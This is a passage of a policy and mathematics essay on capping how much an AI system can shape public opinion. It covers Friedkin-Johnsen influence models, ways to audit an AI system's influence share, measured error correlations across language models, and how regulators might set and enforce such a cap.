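If a group tolerates half a point of error from the system, and the system is typically wrong by 10 points, the cap c is 5%. If the system is typically wrong by only 2 points, c is 25%. This limits the damage from the system's own errors, but doesn't account for any crowd errors that the system would have corrected.

Someone independent of the developer would have to measure σ_A. Tian and colleagues suggest measuring people's biases on benchmark tasks with known answers in the same domain, or learning them from a shared track record on resolved questions. Either method would work for an AI system, as long as the system has not seen the answers. However, its typical error on questions nobody can yet answer may be quite different from the measured error.

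### The nearest existing proposals

Nobody appears to have published a proposal to cap an AI system's share of influence, although a consultation response or draft bill could easily contain one that has gone unnoticed. The closest formal requirement is the minimum level of filtering in Bos and Bosi's model, which limits an AI system's error instead of its influence. If resharing multiplies errors by 1.3 and people catch 10% of them, a regulator must filter out at least 64% of the system's error when people get 20% of their information from AI, but only 8% when they get half. Because this requirement weakens as people use more AI, it cannot replace a cap on influence.

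German media regulators have come closest to such a cap in practice. Their association, die medienanstalten, recommends considering a separate legal category for AI-generated content, with rules that reflect how much AI systems affect the variety and visibility of what people can find (*Handlungsempfehlungen GVK Gutachten 2026*, 2026). Such a category would settle which services a cap applies to, but not how to calculate their shares.

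### Checking with a known trust matrix

If an auditor knows everyone's weights and susceptibilities, checking the cap takes one system of linear equations. Let xᵢ be the weight of a non-updating system's answer in person i's final opinion. Then

xᵢ = λᵢ[βᵢ + (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ],

where βᵢ is the fraction of attention that person i gives the system and Cᵢⱼ is the part of the remaining attention that goes to person j. There is one equation per person, and the share is the average of the solutions. Boudourides (2026), in *Friedkin-Johnsen Social Influence Dynamics on Networks*, gives the general solution for any number of sources that never move.

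Take the group of three from the first section, with a susceptibility of 0.9 for everyone. Person 2 now gives an AI system 10% of their attention and person 1 the rest. The other two never use the system. The equations are

x₁ = 0.45x₂ + 0.45x₃, x₂ = 0.81x₁ + 0.09 and x₃ = 0.9x₂,

and the solutions are 0.250, 0.293 and 0.263. The system's share is 27%, although its average direct weight is only 3.3%.

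Shrinate and Tripathy point out that inverting the matrix is very inefficient for large networks. An auditor can avoid the inversion by starting with every xᵢ at zero and applying the equations repeatedly. Each round multiplies the error by at most λ, so reducing it a thousandfold takes at most 66 rounds if λ is 0.9 and 688 if it is 0.99.

The data are a bigger problem than the computation. Boudourides also derives how the final opinions respond to one person's susceptibility, λ. In the group of three, the system's share rises by about 0.8 percentage points if person 1's λ increases by 0.01, by 1.0 if person 2's does and by 0.5 if person 3's does. So an auditor with a limited budget should measure person 2's λ most carefully.

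Errors in the trust matrix matter too, and Boudourides bounds their effect on final opinions. For a single source and a common λ, the argument simplifies. If nobody's row has more than a fraction ε of its weight in the wrong place, the calculated share is off by at most

ελ/(1 − λ).

If ε is 1%, the error in the measured share is one percentage point when λ is 0.5 and nine when λ is 0.9. An auditor enforcing a 5% cap in a population where λ is 0.9 would need a very accurate map of the network to be sure of the result.

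### Finding the worst case

An auditor who knows only a range for each weight can look for the largest share the AI system could have under any weights in those ranges. Research on search engines has solved almost the same problem. *Ergodic Control and Polyhedral approaches to PageRank Optimization* (Fercoq, Akian and colleagues, 2010) considers a webmaster who can change some of a site's links and wants the highest possible PageRank. If everyone has the same susceptibility and the AI system is treated as a page that links only to itself, the system's PageRank equals its influence share. The webmaster then corresponds to an imaginary opponent who picks the weights that make that share as large as possible.

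Fercoq and colleagues treat the task as a *Markov decision process*, in which something moves at random from state to state and a decision in each state sets the odds of the next move. Here the states are people, the moves trace an opinion back to its origin, and the decision is how a person divides their attention within the permitted ranges.

The calculation runs in rounds, with the source fixed at 1 and every person starting at 0. In each round, each person first gives every contact the minimum permitted weight. They then give as much of the remaining weight as possible to whoever has the highest current value, then to the next highest, and so on. Their new value is λ times the resulting weighted average. Each person's value converges to their largest possible xᵢ, and one set of weights achieves all these maximums at once.

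Suppose that in the group of three, person 2 gives the AI system between 5% and 15% of their attention. Person 1 gives person 2 between 30% and 70% and person 3 the rest. Person 3 gives person 2 at least 90% and person 1 whatever remains. The possible shares are:

| What the auditor does not know exactly | Lowest share | Highest share |
|---|---|---|
| Only how people weight one another | 25% | 28% |
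| Only person 2's weight on the system | 15% | 36% |
| Both | 14% | 38% |

In this example, the direct weight matters far more than the details of who listens to whom, even though those details have wider ranges.

Fercoq and colleagues prove that a computer can solve such problems in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. This holds even when some links are optional, in which case finding the optimum takes longer than computing PageRank by a factor of only about the logarithm of the number of pages. They tested their methods on up to 400,000 web pages from New Zealand's universities. On a smaller network of 1,500 pages, allowing each page of one site to change up to 20% of its link weights raised the site's total PageRank by at most 22.6%.

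These results require the range for each person to be independent of everyone else's. That might not hold if, for example, an auditor knows from a company's records how much people use a system in total, but not who uses it most. Fercoq and colleagues can handle some constraints that link different pages, but only those that are linear in how often a random surfer follows each link. A limit on people's average direct weight is not of that form. Fercoq and colleagues also cite a proof by Csáji, Jungers and Blondel that the problem is NP-complete if some links exclude others, which makes a fast general method very unlikely.

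An incomplete map of the network can also cause errors in the calculated influence shares. Fercoq and colleagues bound this kind of error, and for influence shares their bound becomes 2λ^(R+1), where R is the number of steps from a person to the nearest part of the network missing from the map. To keep this bound below one percentage point, the map has to reach 7 steps from the person if λ is 0.5 and 50 steps if λ is 0.9. In most social networks, nearly everyone is within seven steps of any given person, so a local map is of little use for this purpose.

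### A bound without a map

If the auditor knows an upper limit λ on everyone's susceptibility and an upper limit β on everyone's direct weight, the share of a non-updating source cannot exceed

λβ / (1 − λ + λβ),

whatever the network looks like. To prove it, start with every xᵢ at zero and apply the equation

xᵢ = λᵢ[βᵢ + (1 − βᵢ) Σⱼ Cᵢⱼxⱼ]

repeatedly. A higher λᵢ never lowers the right-hand side, and neither does a higher value of any xⱼ. A higher βᵢ never lowers it either, because it moves attention from people, whose values are at most 1, to the source, whose value is exactly 1. Raising anyone's λᵢ or βᵢ therefore cannot lower any of the values in any round, or in the limit.

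If we raise everyone's susceptibility to λ and direct weight to β, the earlier share formula for a common λ and β applies and gives exactly the bound. The bound holds for the source's weight in each individual's final opinion as well as in the average, so it also applies to every subgroup of the population.

With λ ≤ 0.9 and β ≤ 0.01, the share is at most 0.009/0.109, or about 8.3%. To guarantee a 5% cap with the same limit on β, the auditor would have to show that nobody's λ exceeds 0.84. If λ could be 1, the formula gives an upper bound of 100% for any positive β, which doesn't limit the share.

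In that case, a cap that covers a fixed period, such as a short campaign, may be verifiable even if a permanent one is not. After t rounds, the share is at most 1 − (1 − β)ᵗ, even if nobody is attached to their starting opinion. With β at 1%, this is 4.9% after five rounds and 9.6% after ten.

The bound's weakness is that both limits must hold for everybody. Keeping the average within them is not enough, because everyone else may listen to one heavy user. Some people already consult chatbots about almost everything. With a direct weight of one-third and a λ of 0.9, the bound is 75%.

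The auditor can get around this by treating heavy users as if they were part of the system. If they make up a fraction h of the population, and nobody else gives the system and the heavy users together more than β′ of their attention, the share is at most

h + (1 − h)λβ′ / (1 − λ + λβ′).

With 2% heavy users, a β′ of 3% and a λ of 0.9, this comes to 23%. The auditor no longer needs to know how much the heavy users rely on the system, but does need to know how much attention other people give those users.

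### What opinion data can identify

All of these checks need estimates of λ and β. Suppose an auditor can record everyone's opinion in every round. According to the Friedkin–Johnsen model, person i's next opinion is a weighted sum of other people's current opinions plus a constant,

(1 − λᵢ)yᵢ(0) + λᵢβᵢa.

A regression of each person's opinion on what others thought one round earlier estimates the weights and the constant. But the constant includes both the person's attachment to their own starting opinion and the pull of an AI system whose opinion never changes, so the regression can't separate the two.

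The auditor can separate the weight on the person's starting opinion from the weight on the system because all the weights must sum to 1. Suppose someone started at 60, the system's answer is 100, the weights on other people sum to 0.85 and the constant is 10. The two remaining weights then sum to 0.15, and 60 times the first plus 100 times the second is 10. The weight on the starting opinion is 0.125, and the weight on the system is 0.025. But if the true constant is 9.5, the weight on the system is half as large. The estimate becomes even less reliable if the system's answer is close to where the person started. If the person began by adopting the system's answer, the auditor cannot separate the two weights.

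Learning the whole trust matrix takes a lot of data. In a village of a thousand people, each person has about a thousand unknown weights, and each round provides one equation per person. Opinions soon settle during a discussion, so later rounds add little information. New topics add variation, but this only helps if people use the same weights for every topic. The language-model groups in the earlier experiments did not. If each person listens to only a few others, methods that look for sparse solutions can sometimes work with far fewer observations, but they would still need repeated, honest reports of what everyone thinks.

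A developer could avoid estimating the matrix by varying the system's answers at random, as in an experiment on AI advice. The answers could vary by town, but the experiment would have to be large. Suppose the answers differ by 10 points, and towns' average opinions would otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 2 points. To estimate the share with a standard error of one percentage point, the developer would need 800 towns in each group. Influence between towns would usually shrink the difference between the groups and make the share look too small. Deliberately giving some towns worse answers would also be hard to justify, except perhaps where experts disagree by as much as the answers differ.

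### Letting the network compute its own shares

Calculating even one person's social power normally requires the whole trust matrix and everyone's susceptibility. Tian, Fontan and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamical models for distributed social power perception in Friedkin-Johnsen influence networks*, propose a way for people to work it out from local information. Everyone starts with any guess p about their own power and repeatedly updates it by

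pᵢ ← (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ [λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ)] Wⱼᵢpⱼ + (1 − λᵢ)/n.

Each person needs to know the size of the group, who listens to them, how much weight each listener gives them, and each listener's susceptibility and current guess. If everyone keeps at least some attachment to their starting opinion, the guesses converge exponentially to the true values, even if the network is disconnected or some initial guesses are absurd. In one simulation with 15 people, the guesses started between −3 and 3.

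The factor λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ) is essential because a listener who yields a lot keeps little power, so their low p understates how much influence passed through them. Tian, Fontan and colleagues show that a seemingly natural version of the rule without this correction for relative stubbornness does not converge to the true shares.

For an AI system that never updates, λᵢ is 0 and the rule becomes a sum over its users. Each user contributes their power times the weight they give the system times λⱼ/(1 − λⱼ). If everyone has the same λ and β and the population is large, this sum reproduces the share formula.

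The developer would know who its users are, but not how much they believe its answers or how much power they have. Users would have to report both, and they could not calculate their own power without similar reports from the people who listen to them. The result is also very sensitive to susceptibility when λ is close to 1. The proof assumes that everyone follows the rule honestly, but a company close to its cap would have a reason to underreport. The method looks practical for people in a small organisation or for a network of software agents. Its main use in a national audit would be to show which quantities a survey has to collect.

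### Systems that err together

Even a perfectly measured cap on each system could fail if several systems make the same mistakes. Suppose k systems have a combined share of c, divided equally. Each has error variance σ_A², and any two have errors with correlation r. Their combined error has k variance terms and k(k − 1) covariance terms, each multiplied by (c/k)², so they contribute

c²σ_A²[1/k + (1 − 1/k)r]

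to the squared error of the group's opinion. If r is 0, the contribution shrinks towards zero as k grows. If r is positive, it never falls below c²σ_A²r, however many systems there are.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured r for nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Across 1,000 items, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. This makes the expression in square brackets 0.459, so the nine models were worth 1/0.459, or 2.18, independent ones. With that correlation, an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

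All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. The average correlation was between 0.33 and 0.44 on three other sets of questions, and it rose to 0.46 when the models reasoned step by step before answering.

People also make the same mistakes as one another, but less often. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones on the same kinds of task, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.08 to 0.16.

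Other studies find different values. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open-weight models on factual claims and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their written answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, had 20 models rate how well CVs matched job descriptions. For models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65. This figure is probably too high, because they measured each model's error as its difference from a human rating, and any mistake in that rating appears in every model's error.

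Kim and colleagues also studied multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. This is a rate of agreement, not a correlation, so it cannot be used as r in the formula.

The table shows what these correlations mean for systems that together have a 20% share. Each entry is the share at which a single system would do as much damage:

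| Error correlation r | 1 system | 4 systems with 5% each | 20 systems with 1% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 10% | 4.5% |
| 0.25 | 20% | 13% | 11% |
| 0.39 | 20% | 15% | 13% |
| 0.65 | 20% | 17% | 16% |

Twenty systems with a 1% share each would satisfy a 5% cap on individual systems, but at the correlation Kohli measured, they would do as much damage as one system with a 13% share.

The measured correlations are a rough guide to r. Kohli and Gorbett et al. record whether an answer is wrong, but the formula depends on the size and direction of the error. If one model's answer is too high and another's is too low, both are wrong, but averaging them partly cancels their errors. The correlation also varies with the questions, so an auditor would have to measure it on the kind of questions the cap covers.

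Pairwise correlations don't determine how often systems all fail together, either. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives an example with three models that are each wrong half the time and whose errors are uncorrelated in pairs. In one version, the three are never all wrong at once, but two are wrong on three-quarters of the questions. In the other, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. The squared error of an average is the same in both, but a majority vote is wrong 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Setting a cap to protect majority decisions would therefore require data on joint failures as well as on r.

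### What counts as one source

A developer could try to meet a cap by selling one system under several names. A cap on the combined, correlation-adjusted share would stop this from working. Copies of one system have an r of 1, so the expression in square brackets is 1 for any number of names, and the adjusted share does not change.

The same adjustment also covers systems that have different owners but behave alike. In Kohli's data, two models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, only slightly above the 0.39 average for models from different companies. Each of the three most similar pairs joined models from different companies, and the highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gorbett and colleagues found a larger gap, 0.36 within model families and 0.26 across them, when they used one type of probe to read models' judgments from internal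 activations.

Kim and colleagues also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. A rule based on company ownership, as in media law, would count them as two independent sources.

Newer models may well be more alike. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even after accounting for shared developers. When Kohli kept only the best model from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell from 2.18 to 1.93. The models in these studies are no longer the strongest available, so a regulator would need to repeat the measurements for each new generation of models.

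Developers could also manipulate r by adding random errors to each version of a system, which would lower the correlation without removing the shared error. Suppose each version has a common error with variance τ² and its own added noise with variance ν². Then σ_A² is τ² + ν² and r is τ²/(τ² + ν²), so their product is always τ². An auditor should therefore set the limit in terms of the covariance, rσ_A², which added noise cannot reduce.

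### What a developer can control

A developer controls how its system answers, but not how many people use it, how much they believe it or whom they tell. If a few influential editors begin to rely on the system, its share can jump without any change to the product, and the developer could then be in breach of a legal cap.

When a broadcaster's share of television viewing exceeds a limit, Germany restricts its further expansion but doesn't treat its popularity as an offence. A cap on influence could similarly require an AI company above the limit to stop adding its system to more products until its share fell. But a broadcaster can check its audience figures every day, while an AI company would have to wait for an uncertain estimate of its share.

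Developers have some influence over direct weight. They can show a range of credible answers, link to evidence or decline to give an estimate. These choices help only if people respond to them, and a cautious tone could even make a system more persuasive.

Developers can control a system's accuracy more easily than its share. A system with share c and typical error σ_A typically moves public opinion cσ_A away from the truth, so halving its error reduces this shift as much as halving its share. A regulator could therefore limit the product cσ_A. If a system's share doubled, its developer would have to halve its error or reduce its use. This would combine a cap with the kind of error control that Bos and Bosi recommend.

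### Accurate and inaccurate systems

Limiting the product of a system's share and its typical error also answers much of the objection that a cap treats good and bad sources alike. If the tolerated shift is half a point, a system that is typically wrong by 10 points could have a share of 5%, and one that is typically wrong by 1 point could have 50%. A system that is typically wrong by half a point or less would face no cap.

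The drawback is that accuracy can change much faster than influence. Suppose a system with a typical error of 1 point has earned a 50% share, and a faulty update raises its error to 10 points. It now typically moves public opinion by 5 points, ten times the tolerated amount, and its share will not fall until people notice. That may take a long time if they also use the system to check facts.

A legislature could guard against this by adding a fixed ceiling on the share of any system, however accurate. The ceiling would come from the same formula, using the worst error the system might plausibly make and the largest shift the public could tolerate in an emergency. If these are 10 points and 2 points, the ceiling would be 20%. It would sometimes make the public less accurate in ordinary times, particularly on questions where most people hold a misconception that the system does not share.
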